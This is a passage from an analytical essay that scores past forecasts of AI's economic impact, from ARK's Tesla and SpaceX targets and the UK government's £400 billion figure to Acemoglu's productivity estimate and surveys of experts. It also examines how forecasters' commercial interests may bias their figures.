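These results all concern one company, and several of the forecast periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent tests than targets. ARK was right to expect a huge rise when Tesla was worth less than $150 billion. It later forecast further rises of four to fifteen times from much higher prices, but those haven't happened so far.

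ARK's most striking success since then is its valuation of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. In June 2025, ARK and the research firm Mach33 estimated that SpaceX would be worth about $2.5 trillion in 2030, with a bear case of $1.7 trillion and a bull case of $3.1 trillion. Investors had valued the company at $350 billion six months earlier. SpaceX briefly reached the $2.5 trillion estimate in June 2026.

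The forecast was for 2030, so it is still open. It is also much easier for a price to reach a target at some point in five years than to be there at the end, as the 2018 Tesla forecast shows. ARK attributed most of SpaceX's forecast value to Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, but SpaceX now also develops frontier AI models. Part of the rise probably came from this business, which ARK hadn't counted.

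ARK has since become far more optimistic. In October 2026 it forecast that SpaceX and Tesla would together have $3.8 trillion of revenue in 2031. SpaceX's 62% share would be about $2.4 trillion, nearly as much as ARK had recently expected the company to be worth.

### The AI claims in *Big Ideas*

Most of the AI forecasts in *Big Ideas* are for 2030 or later, but ARK also made some forecasts of training costs for earlier years. In 2020 ARK's researchers wrote that the cost of training a standard image-recognition program had fallen from $1,000 in 2017 to about $10, and should fall to $1 by the end of the year. Stanford University's AI Index put the cost of training a comparable system at $4.59 in 2021. The cost was still falling, but far more slowly than ARK had forecast.

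*Big Ideas 2023* assumed a slower decline of 70% a year. At that rate, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would fall from $450,000 in 2022 to about $3,600 by the end of 2026 and $30 in 2030. Testing this would require someone to train such a model as cheaply as possible, and companies have little reason to build one that weak.

The same report estimated that AI software could bring in up to $14 trillion of revenue in 2030. Gartner put AI software at $283 billion in 2025, so revenue would have to more than double every year for five years. Forecasts of AI revenue have usually been too low, but they would have to be too low by an exceptional margin for revenue to reach $14 trillion. ARK's figure is also an estimate of potential revenue, based on assumptions about how much work AI would do and what share of the value its vendors would keep.

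Another of ARK's claims looks more reasonable now than when it was made. In April 2022, before ChatGPT, Keeney wrote that companies selling access to large AI models could be worth up to $20 trillion by 2030. At 20 times revenue, that valuation would require $1 trillion in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $100 billion a year by July 2026, so their revenue would have to grow by about 78% a year for four years to reach $1 trillion. That is fast growth, but their revenue has recently grown faster.

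ARK's forecast for market value has also done well so far. In 2020 and 2021 it expected deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI, to add about $30 trillion to the world's stock markets over the next 15 to 20 years. Nvidia was worth roughly $0.3 trillion at the start of 2021 and about $3 trillion by June 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Its gain over those three and a half years equaled nearly a tenth of the forecast total. The full forecast will be hard to score even at the end of the period, because nobody can say exactly how much of Microsoft's or Google's value comes from deep learning, and a market crash could erase much of the gains.

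### Long horizons and open models

ARK argues that most analysts look only a year or so ahead and so undervalue technologies that take longer to pay off. In a long-range forecast, a small delay also has a large effect on the target. Keeney showed that extending the 2022 model by one year, to 2027, raised the target price considerably. By this reasoning, the Tesla forecasts may still come true, but later than ARK predicted.

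The delay is hard to measure. If Tesla's shares grew 16% a year, as they did from March 2021 to the end of 2025, they would reach $1,000, the price ARK expected for 2025, in 2031. At 9% a year, their growth rate from March 2021 to November 2026, they would reach it in 2038. ARK has also set a later target year with each new model. By the end of 2025, when the 2021 forecast came due, ARK had published three newer ones and its current target was for 2029. The old models are still online, but an investor who followed only the latest target would never see ARK miss one.

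The case for publishing the models is stronger. Keeney wrote that ARK publishes them to get criticism that will improve its research, and it did get some. In 2021, CleanTechnica used ARK's figures to question ARK's assumptions about cash flow, car sales and Tesla's dominance in robotaxis, and the doubts about car sales and robotaxis proved right. Those doubts would have been much harder to raise if ARK had published only its target of $3,000. Because ARK published its inputs, readers can also see that it came close on the launch date in 2024 but was far too high on car sales and robotaxi revenue.

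Outside criticism doesn't seem to have made the targets more cautious, though. ARK, which owns Tesla shares, warns in its disclosures that its forecasts reflect an "inherent bias toward higher expected returns". Readers can correct for that bias by entering their own ranges, but the press reports the price that ARK's ranges produce.

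## What forecasters gain from their figures

ARK owns the shares it values, so it can gain from a high forecast. In 2023 Tesla made up nearly 10% of ARK's main fund. If Tesla's price doubled and nothing else changed, the fund would grow by almost a tenth, and so would ARK's fees, which are a percentage of the fund's assets. A bold forecast can also attract new investors before Tesla has done anything to justify it. But if ARK is wrong about Tesla, its clients lose money and can see the loss in the fund's daily price, a risk few other forecasters face.

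Consultancies earn money by helping companies adopt AI. They gain most when AI's potential looks enormous but companies seem to be benefiting little so far, because they sell help in closing that gap. One would expect a firm with this incentive to publish both high estimates of AI's potential and gloomy surveys of its results, and McKinsey publishes both.

Gartner and IDC sell research to vendors and buyers. Vendors' managers want the market to look large when they ask their boards for money, but companies that buy AI need accurate spending forecasts to set their budgets. The upward bias should therefore be weaker than at consultancies, especially in spending forecasts.

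Banks earn fees from selling companies' new shares and bonds and from advising on mergers. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) points out that the pressure on analysts to please companies extends beyond the bank's existing clients, since the bank may hope to win business from any company they cover.

### Publicity

A figure in the trillions can get a firm into newspapers whose readers would never open its reports. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1997), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out what happens when employers reward forecasters for publicity as well as accuracy. In their model, a forecaster who predicts the value x can expect to earn

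base pay − s × (x − μ)² + b × P × f(x) ÷ n(x)

Here μ is the average of the possible outcomes, f(x) is the chance that forecast x turns out right, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who chose x. P is the value of the publicity for being right, which the successful forecasters share. The employer sets the weights on accuracy (s) and publicity (b).

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that economic growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. Their employers care only about publicity, which is shared equally among those whose forecasts are correct. If they all forecast 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. The first to switch to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters keep switching until 50 of them predict 2%, 25 predict 1% and 25 predict 3%. Half of them now publish a number they consider less likely than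 2%, but the average forecast is still 2%.

Twenty years of US growth forecasts fit the model. Many forecasters regularly strayed far from the average forecast, even though it was more accurate than almost any individual's. How far they strayed depended on their industry.

So a desire for publicity can spread forecasts out without making them too high on average. But Laster and colleagues assumed the publicity goes to whoever turns out to be right. Journalists report a ten-year forecast of AI's value on the day it comes out, so a firm gets publicity for a striking number long before anyone can check it.

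The Next Web reported that PwC, the source of the $15.7 trillion figure, also found in 2026 that 56% of chief executives had got "nothing out of" their AI investments. The same article cites an MIT Media Lab finding that 95% of organisations see no measurable returns from AI. That is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's survey, in which 40% of respondents reported cost savings, unless the MIT researchers defined "measurable" much more strictly.

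The article also calls the gap between McKinsey's $4.4 trillion and Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.5% productivity gain "a hundredfold difference". But 0.5% of world output is about $570 billion, so the gap is roughly eightfold.

### Evidence from stock analysts

The best evidence that forecasters' interests shift their forecasts comes from studies of sell-side analysts, because many of them forecast the same company's earnings and the company reports the outcome within a year or so. *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism* notes that only 4% of analysts' recommendations between 1995 and 2001 were negative. That doesn't prove bias, because analysts tend not to cover companies they dislike.

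A better test is to compare analysts who have a conflict of interest with analysts who don't. Michaely and Womack did this for companies that had recently gone public, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*. Shares recommended by the bank that had handled the offering did worse than shares recommended by other brokers, both before and after the recommendation, and investors didn't fully allow for the bias.

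Hong and Kacperczyk, in *Competition and Bias*, measured how far competition restrains analysts' optimism. When two brokers merge and each has an analyst covering the same company, they usually dismiss one of them, so the company loses an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. They studied 15 such mergers between 1980 and 2005, which affected 948 companies' shares, and compared how forecasts changed for these shares and for similar ones that the merging brokers hadn't both covered.

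The average forecast was too high by 2.7% of the share price. For a $100 share that earned $5, analysts would have forecast about $7.70, an error ratio of 1.5. When a company lost one analyst, the forecast rose by another 13 cents. The rise was 78 cents if five or fewer analysts had covered the company, but only about 3 cents if more than 20 had, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Analysts at other brokers also became more optimistic, so the change wasn't simply due to which analyst lost their job.

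In the Global Settlement of 2003, US regulators punished 12 large investment banks for biased research. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study by Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that compared each analyst's recommendation with the median recommendation for the same share from 1998 to 2009. At the punished banks, the bias towards clients fell by as much as 81% after the settlement and was gone by the end of the period. New rules applied to the whole industry at the same time, but other large banks stayed about as biased as before. Punishment, or the fear of more of it, seems to have reduced bias more than the rules did.

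The problem came back in other forms, even at the punished banks. The industry's regulator later fined ten firms, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, for using their research to compete for Toys "R" Us's investment banking business (*2014-2015 Developments in Banking Law*, 2015). Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, found that when analysts cover a bank that is a likely future employer, their first earnings forecast of the year is relatively optimistic and their last is relatively pessimistic, which makes it easier for the bank to beat expectations when it reports. The pattern became stronger after the settlement.

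Research can be useful despite a conflict of interest. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 "top picks", the shares analysts recommend most strongly. Top picks were more likely than ordinary "buy" recommendations to be shares of the bank's own clients, but they were also better investments.

Little comparable research exists on reports about a whole technology, and the findings on stock analysts apply only partly. Competition probably restrains AI forecasters less than it restrains stock analysts. Twenty analysts may forecast the same company's earnings, but PwC, McKinsey and IDC each estimate a different quantity, so one firm's number rarely shows that another's is too high. It may also take ten years to check a forecast against the outcome. The 2003 settlement covered banks' research on companies,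 not consultancies' reports on AI. However, AI forecasters also have less temptation to exaggerate. A bank that offends Nvidia could lose Nvidia's next bond sale, but no single client is likely to leave because the bank put AI's effect on world GDP at 3% instead of 7%.

### The UK government's £400 billion

The UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, put AI's gain for the economy at £400 billion by 2030. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, asked ministers that month where the figure came from and got no response, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026), a summary of an article in WIRED.

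The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the source of the £400 billion estimate in a written answer on 26 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The consultancy Public First had produced the estimate in 2023 for a report that Google commissioned. Narayan added that the government now expected £55 billion to £140 billion, with a central estimate of £120 billion, and called these numbers "hugely uncertain". Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that Narayan didn't withdraw the £400 billion estimate.

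In *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), the consultancy Public First asked a language model how likely AI was to halve the time taken by each of 17,000 work tasks in a US database. The firm used the answers to work out how much of each occupation AI could automate, weighted the occupations by employment and wages, and converted the result to the UK workforce. It assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years. According to Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023), the estimate didn't account for AI's impact on some jobs and businesses.

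Both estimates appear to be for a single year, 2030. Public First equated its £400 billion with growth of 2.6% a year, which would add £400 billion to £500 billion to the yearly output of an economy of about £2.5 trillion after six or seven years. It later called the figure "annual" in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* (Stanton, 2025). Public First described the gain as "value", whereas the government uses gross value added (GVA), which is close to GDP. But Public First gave its estimate for the European Union, made the same year, in GVA, according to *Google's Impact in the EU27 2023* (Murphy, 2023), so it probably meant much the same thing by "value". The government also counts AI of every kind and investment in data, while Public First counted only generative AI, so the government's figure should be the larger of the two, but it is less than a third of Public First's.

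UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) explains how officials arrived at the lower figure. In its middle scenario, the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.97 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth, or 10.1% over ten years. Officials assumed that the gain would arrive in line with adoption, which would rise by a constant percentage each year from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. It would reach 19.2% in 2030, so

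gain in 2030 = 10.1% × (19.2 ÷ 47) × £2,840 billion ≈ £117 billion

In the government's fastest scenario, the ten-year gain is 13.5%, which would be worth £383 billion if all of it arrived by 2030. That is almost the same as Public First's £400 billion. Officials got £140 billion, the top of their range, because they expected only 37% of the gain by then. Almost all of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from different assumptions about how fast the gain arrives. Jonathan Dupont, head of economics at Public First (now PF Global), gave WIRED the same explanation, saying the government assumed much slower adoption than had looked possible in 2023. PF Global hasn't changed its view of AI's potential, but its central estimate for 2030 is now "much closer" to the government's.

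The government's number also depends heavily on the shape of the adoption curve. If adoption rose in a straight line from 5% to 47%, it would reach about 30% in 2030, and the central estimate would be £184 billion instead of £117 billion.

Nobody has shown that Google influenced the estimate, and Public First's report states that Google supplied no additional data and didn't endorse the estimates. In practice, though, Google did endorse the £400 billion figure. The head of Google UK cited it in the report's foreword, and the report listed the policies Google wanted, including more public computing capacity and regulation that wouldn't hold back innovation. Google later cited the figure again in its own policy paper. It is also among the companies providing courses for the government's AI training programme, which officials promoted using the same figure.

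The £400bn figure lost its conditions and its source as people repeated it. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) said AI could create this value "under the right conditions". Skills England, a government agency, named the Google report as the source in the UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), but the agency's press release credited the government's own action plan. Workplace Journal's *Businesses face £400bn growth loss without urgent AI skills boost* (2025) turned the possible gain into a loss.

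Ministers had the lower estimate by November 2025, according to WIRED. Officials published the calculation behind it on 28 January 2026, but on the same day *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), a post on Skills England's blog, still used £400 billion. When the government switched to the new range, a press release gave only the top of it, "up to £140 billion".

A different £400 billion figure comes from BCG's *The UK’s £1 Trillion AI Opportunity*, which estimates that widespread use of off-the-shelf AI tools would add that total to UK GDP over a decade. The final column below converts each estimate to a single year, assuming a £3 trillion economy at the end of BCG's decade.

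| Estimate | Headline amount | Period | Gain in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Google | Over £400 billion | By 2030 | About £400 billion |
| UK government | £55–140 billion | In 2030 | £55–140 billion |
| BCG, off-the-shelf tools | £400 billion | Total over a decade | About £90 billion |
| BCG, with deeper custom tools | £1 trillion | Total over a decade | About £250 billion |

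Public First has also worked for Microsoft. Microsoft's *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* describes the £550 billion as an opportunity "over the next 10 years". That is much smaller than Public First's estimate for Google if it is a ten-year total, but larger if it is the gain in 2035 alone.

### How the firms reply

McKinsey says that its partners fund the McKinsey Global Institute and that no business, government or other institution commissions its work. That rules out an arrangement like Google's with Public First. But McKinsey's partners share the profits from its consulting, so the institute's funding comes from people who gain when companies buy advice on AI. PF Global told WIRED that its research was independent and that it made all the assumptions itself. This may well be true, but a consultancy that hopes for more work from Google would know which findings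 Google would like without being told.

Forecasters can also argue that they would lose clients if they were badly wrong. This argument should hold for spending forecasts, because a client who budgets from one finds out within a year how accurate it was. It is much weaker for forecasts of AI's value in 2030. McKinsey's 2013 estimate of what AI would save by 2025 was far too high, and by 2025 the firm had published several newer estimates.

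The firms do publish sceptical work. Goldman's chief economist said AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, which was probably unwelcome to some of the companies borrowing to build data centres. Gartner has warned that owners of AI infrastructure may have to write down more than $4 trillion. These are better evidence of independence than McKinsey's report on disappointing results from AI, which concludes that most companies use AI to speed up existing work and would gain more by redesigning the work around it. The Next Web observed that this advice matches the long projects McKinsey sells.

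McKinsey also uses AI heavily. It says AI saved its staff 1.5 million hours of searching and summarising in a year. Divided among 40,000 consultants, that is about 38 hours each, or less than an hour a week.

### Whether bias explains the errors

Forecasters' commercial interest in high figures could explain why most forecasts of business value and GDP were too high or are on course to be. It doesn't explain why all seven of the spending forecasts scored earlier were too low, since IDC and Gartner sell research to vendors, who would like to read that the AI market will be huge. Gartner's forecasts for 2022 were too high for business value and too low for spending, although it sells both kinds of research to the same clients.

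Bias could still explain forecasters' figures if spending forecasts face more discipline, but discipline should make forecasts accurate, not low. Horton and colleagues show that forecasters' interests sometimes lead them to forecast low, because companies like to beat expectations, but this applies to earnings. A cloud company gains nothing by spending more on data centres than analysts expected. The assumption that growth would soon slow better explains why the spending forecasts were too low.

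Bias as large as that measured among stock analysts would explain little of the error in McKinsey's 2013 figure for office workers, which was too high by a factor of perhaps eight to ten. The analysts' forecasts in the example above were too high by a factor of about 1.5, and conflicts of interest caused only part of that. Bias could be larger, though, where outcomes are harder to check.

In two cases where forecasters with different interests estimated the same thing, the firm with more to gain gave the lower number. BCG, which sells help with AI, expects it to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth. The OECD, an organisation of governments with no AI services to sell, expects 0.4 to 1.3 points. Facebook paid for the 2016 study by Analysis Group, which gave a much lower estimate than PwC's. BCG's interest may show instead in how it presents the result. It added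 up ten years of gains, which let it put £1 trillion in the report's title, and the larger gains in its forecast come from custom tools, which companies are more likely to need help with than off-the-shelf ones.

Goldman's two forecasts from 2023 are also evidence against simple bias. The bank's clients hardly changed between March and the autumn, but its estimate of AI's effect on world GDP fell by more than two thirds once it allowed for slow adoption and for the technology that AI would replace. In forecasts for the UK, the speed of adoption alone accounts for a nearly threefold difference. Forecasters looking ten years ahead have to guess that speed, and they can easily assume that companies will change as fast as the technology does.

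Selective quoting can make forecasts look biased even if they aren't. Suppose ten forecasters are right on average, but each is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The highest of the ten forecasts will usually be nearly three times too high, and if journalists quote only that one, readers will think forecasters exaggerate. McKinsey's $11 trillion for the Internet of Things and the government's £140 billion were each the top of a range. Selective quoting doesn't explain the spending forecasts either, since even Tractica's highest forecast for 2025 was too low.

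Forecasters choose their own methods, so method and motive are hard to separate. PwC gave a reason for replacing negative estimates of AI's effect with zero, and its economists probably believed it. But if the negative estimates had been good for business, someone at PwC might have asked whether the positive ones were noise too.

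## How other forecasters did

If AI's effects are simply hard to predict, people with nothing to sell should have missed by as much as PwC or IDC did. One test compares the firms' forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that the recent trend will continue. Another compares them with forecasts from people outside these firms who answered a similar question at about the same time.

### Continuing the trend

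According to IDC's Spending Guide, AI spending grew from about $8 billion in 2016 to $50.1 billion in 2020, or 58% a year. At that rate, it would have reached $314 billion in 2024. IDC forecast $110 billion for 2024, but its later estimates of actual spending that year are $228 billion and $316 billion.

The table makes the same comparison for other forecasts. The PwC row covers world GDP growth from 2016 to 2025, and its simple rule is PwC's own baseline, which assumes growth at the past average rate. For Tesla, the simple rule is that the share price does not change.

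| Forecast | Forecaster's error ratio | Simple rule's error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2020: AI spending in 2024 | 0.35–0.48 | 0.99–1.38 |
| IDC, 2021: AI spending in 2025 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| PwC, 2017: growth in world GDP to 2025 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| ARK, 2020: Tesla's share price in 2024 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| ARK, 2021: Tesla's share price in 2025 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| ARK, 2022: Tesla's share price in 2026 | 4.3 | 0.93 |

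The rules did better than IDC and PwC. ARK did much better than its rule in 2020, about as well in 2021, and has done much worse since.

The spending rule looks better in hindsight than it would have in 2020, when nobody knew ChatGPT was coming. It will also eventually fail, because no market can grow 58% a year indefinitely.

Research on technology forecasts in general favours short-term forecasts based on trends. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but less good at predicting when.

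Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts by experts and trend-based models of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models came closer, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology, much as IDC underestimated AI spending. Accuracy also varies by field. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked a 1967 list of 100 innovations expected by 2000. Fewer than half had arrived, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had.

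Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to work out how quickly a trend rule gets worse. In the simplest version of their model, growth varies randomly around a steady average, and the typical error is

σ × √(h + h² ÷ m)

Here σ is how much growth varies from year to year, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past growth used to measure the trend. With σ at 20% and m at four, the typical error is a factor of about 1.8 after four years and 4.4 after thirteen, the span of PwC's forecast.

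### Acemoglu's estimate

Trend rules can't be used to predict how much AI will add to productivity, because there is no data on AI's past contributions to extrapolate from. The best-known independent estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published the same year, multiplies four numbers to produce the estimate.

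1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. This comes from a study of what language models and related software could do.
2. Companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images.
3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each such task, the average from two experiments.
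4. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over a decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53% because the experiments behind it used tasks that are easy to learn. From the lower figure, he calculated a GDP gain of about 0.9%.

The method is based on Hulten's theorem, which Acemoglu explained in an article for Project Syndicate. A saving on one task affects the economy in proportion to what the economy spends on it. If a bakery spends 5% of its budget on paperwork and AI makes paperwork 20% cheaper, the bakery's costs fall by 1%.

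The result is so small that people may mistake it for a yearly figure. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, also called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), warned that the 0.71% in an early draft covered ten years. The blogger would have found 0.71 points a year plausible.

### Why Goldman's answer is so much larger

*Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), compares Acemoglu's forecasts with the bank's own, which were that AI would raise US productivity by 9% and GDP by 6.1% over the same decade. Goldman expected AI to automate 25% of all work tasks eventually, whereas Acemoglu's first two inputs give 4.6% within ten years. Replacing 4.6% with 25% in his formula raises the estimated gain in total factor productivity from 0.66% to 3.6%, equivalent to a gain of about 5.4% in labour productivity.

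Goldman's figure after full adoption is 15%. Much of the remaining gap arises because Acemoglu leaves out what displaced workers produce in other jobs and what people produce in kinds of work that don't exist yet. According to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, these additions and the number of automated tasks explain over 80% of the difference. The bank's economists were "quite sympathetic" to the view that many tasks won't be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu told Nathan that the disagreement was more about timing than about what the technology could ultimately do.

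MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs that other economists have used in much the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made their estimate in 2024. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for an institute run by the AI company Anthropic. The cost savings in their columns are converted to percentages here, so multiplying the figures in each column gives slightly lower results than theirs.

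| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these that firms automate | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rise in total factor productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

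Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's. Each choice is defensible on its own, but multiplied together they give a result ten times as large as his. Sina's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (2026) reports that Aghion has since raised his estimate and now expects AI to add 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade.

### Objections to Acemoglu's inputs

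The most serious objection to Acemoglu's numbers is that they are based on the AI of 2023. His 20% comes from a study of what GPT-4 could do, and his 23% is based on a different technology. He argued that most effects within ten years must come from existing technologies and improvements to them, and he doubted that more data and computing power would improve AI models as quickly as the industry expected.

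Those doubts have held up poorly. He expected few, if any, truly transformative changes within ten years in areas such as scientific discovery, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The 20% estimate is almost certainly too low for today's models. The 27% estimate has held up better, since companies that measured productivity on particular tasks reported a median gain of about 30%.

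Nobody knows how far the 23% should rise. Neil Thompson, who worked on the computer vision study, says in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market* that a capable model still needs access to the right information, such as medical records, and has to be cheap enough to run. He expects adoption to take much longer than improvements in AI. Doubling Acemoglu's first two inputs in his formula would give 2.7% over ten years, which is four times his estimate but still far below Goldman's.

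*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues instead that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but set aside the most important ways AI could affect it. Faster research, for example, could matter more than cheaper paperwork. This is a good objection to calling 0.66% a forecast for the economy, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

The high inputs have problems too. Acemoglu puts physical tasks at about half of US work, so Aghion and Bunel's 60% would be hard to reach without capable robots, although the two shares may not use the same measure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework with a wider definition of exposure, which counts a job if AI could automate at least half of its activities. According to Cunningham, its estimate is still only 1.5% by 2035.

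Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports it as roughly 0.55%, with about 5% of tasks automated.

National statistics can't yet show whether Acemoglu's or Goldman's forecast is closer. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concluded that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes. That fits both forecasts, because Goldman expected no measurable effect before 2027. Acemoglu's estimate is the easier one to exceed. If a tenth of the economy became 5% more productive, total productivity would rise by 0.5%, nearly as much as he expects in a decade.

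### What experts expected in 2026

Single estimates are weak evidence of what most informed people think. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

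The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts were paid by the hour. Participants first forecast the US economy, then did so again for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

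These are the median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, currently about 62%.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
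| The same, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, with rapid AI progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The groups agree closely about the next few years. Even with rapid AI progress, the economists' forecast for US growth rises by only 0.8 percentage points, while PwC's main forecast will now be right only if AI adds about 3 points a year to growth worldwide. Economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason, but also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

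Most of the fall in labour force participation that respondents expect by 2050 is due to ageing and other trends. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI by comparing the economists' rapid and slow scenarios.

The median forecasts don't show how uncertain individual economists were. For 2045 to 2049 with rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% growth a year. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run is over the economic effects of capable AI, whereas Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, faster progress in AI won't by itself make the forecasts converge.

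Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and people willing to spend eight hours on it may not be typical. Reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to the growth forecasts, but it can't correct for differences in interest or opinion.

Acemoglu and Goldman's Joseph Briggs also disagree about jobs. Briggs, who forecasts more growth, expects AI to displace 9% of US workers, about 15 million people, over ten years, but he expects nearly all of them to find new work. Acemoglu, who forecasts a much smaller effect on output, expects some lasting damage, with net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years and possibly more later.

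### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

The survey's forecasts are too new to score, but some of the same groups had already made predictions about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of these predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off and expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have done well if stretched to between six and 18 months.

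The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

AI company leaders made the closest forecasts, even though they have the most to gain from high expectations. They may have been well informed, since they see unreleased models. They may also have been lucky that progress sped up while they were predicting fast progress.

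Todd blames his low forecasts partly on the trend he chose. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. He often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new one continued. He also underrated small changes in low scores. If a benchmark score grows at a constant percentage rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

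Superforecasters' revenue forecasts were also too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The error ratio is therefore at most 0.9, and lower if revenue has kept growing. Todd's median forecast was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

These results don't carry over to GDP. Revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, so a revenue forecast could be off by half without noticeably changing a GDP forecast. Much of that revenue also comes from companies, whose gains depend on how they use the AI. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So at least over 18 months, even the people who most underestimated AI were roughly right about its effect on the economy.

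Todd's scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to discuss, and most of them depend on the same surprise, that AI improved faster than before. A group that always expects rapid progress will look skilled in such a period and poor in a slowdown.

### Where consultancies and banks did worse

Research firms did worse than a simple trend rule on AI spending, but other forecasters made the same kind of mistake about revenue. The superforecasters were much closer than S&P Global, although the two forecasts don't cover exactly the same sales. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly reached S&P Global's 2029 forecast for all generative AI software three years early.

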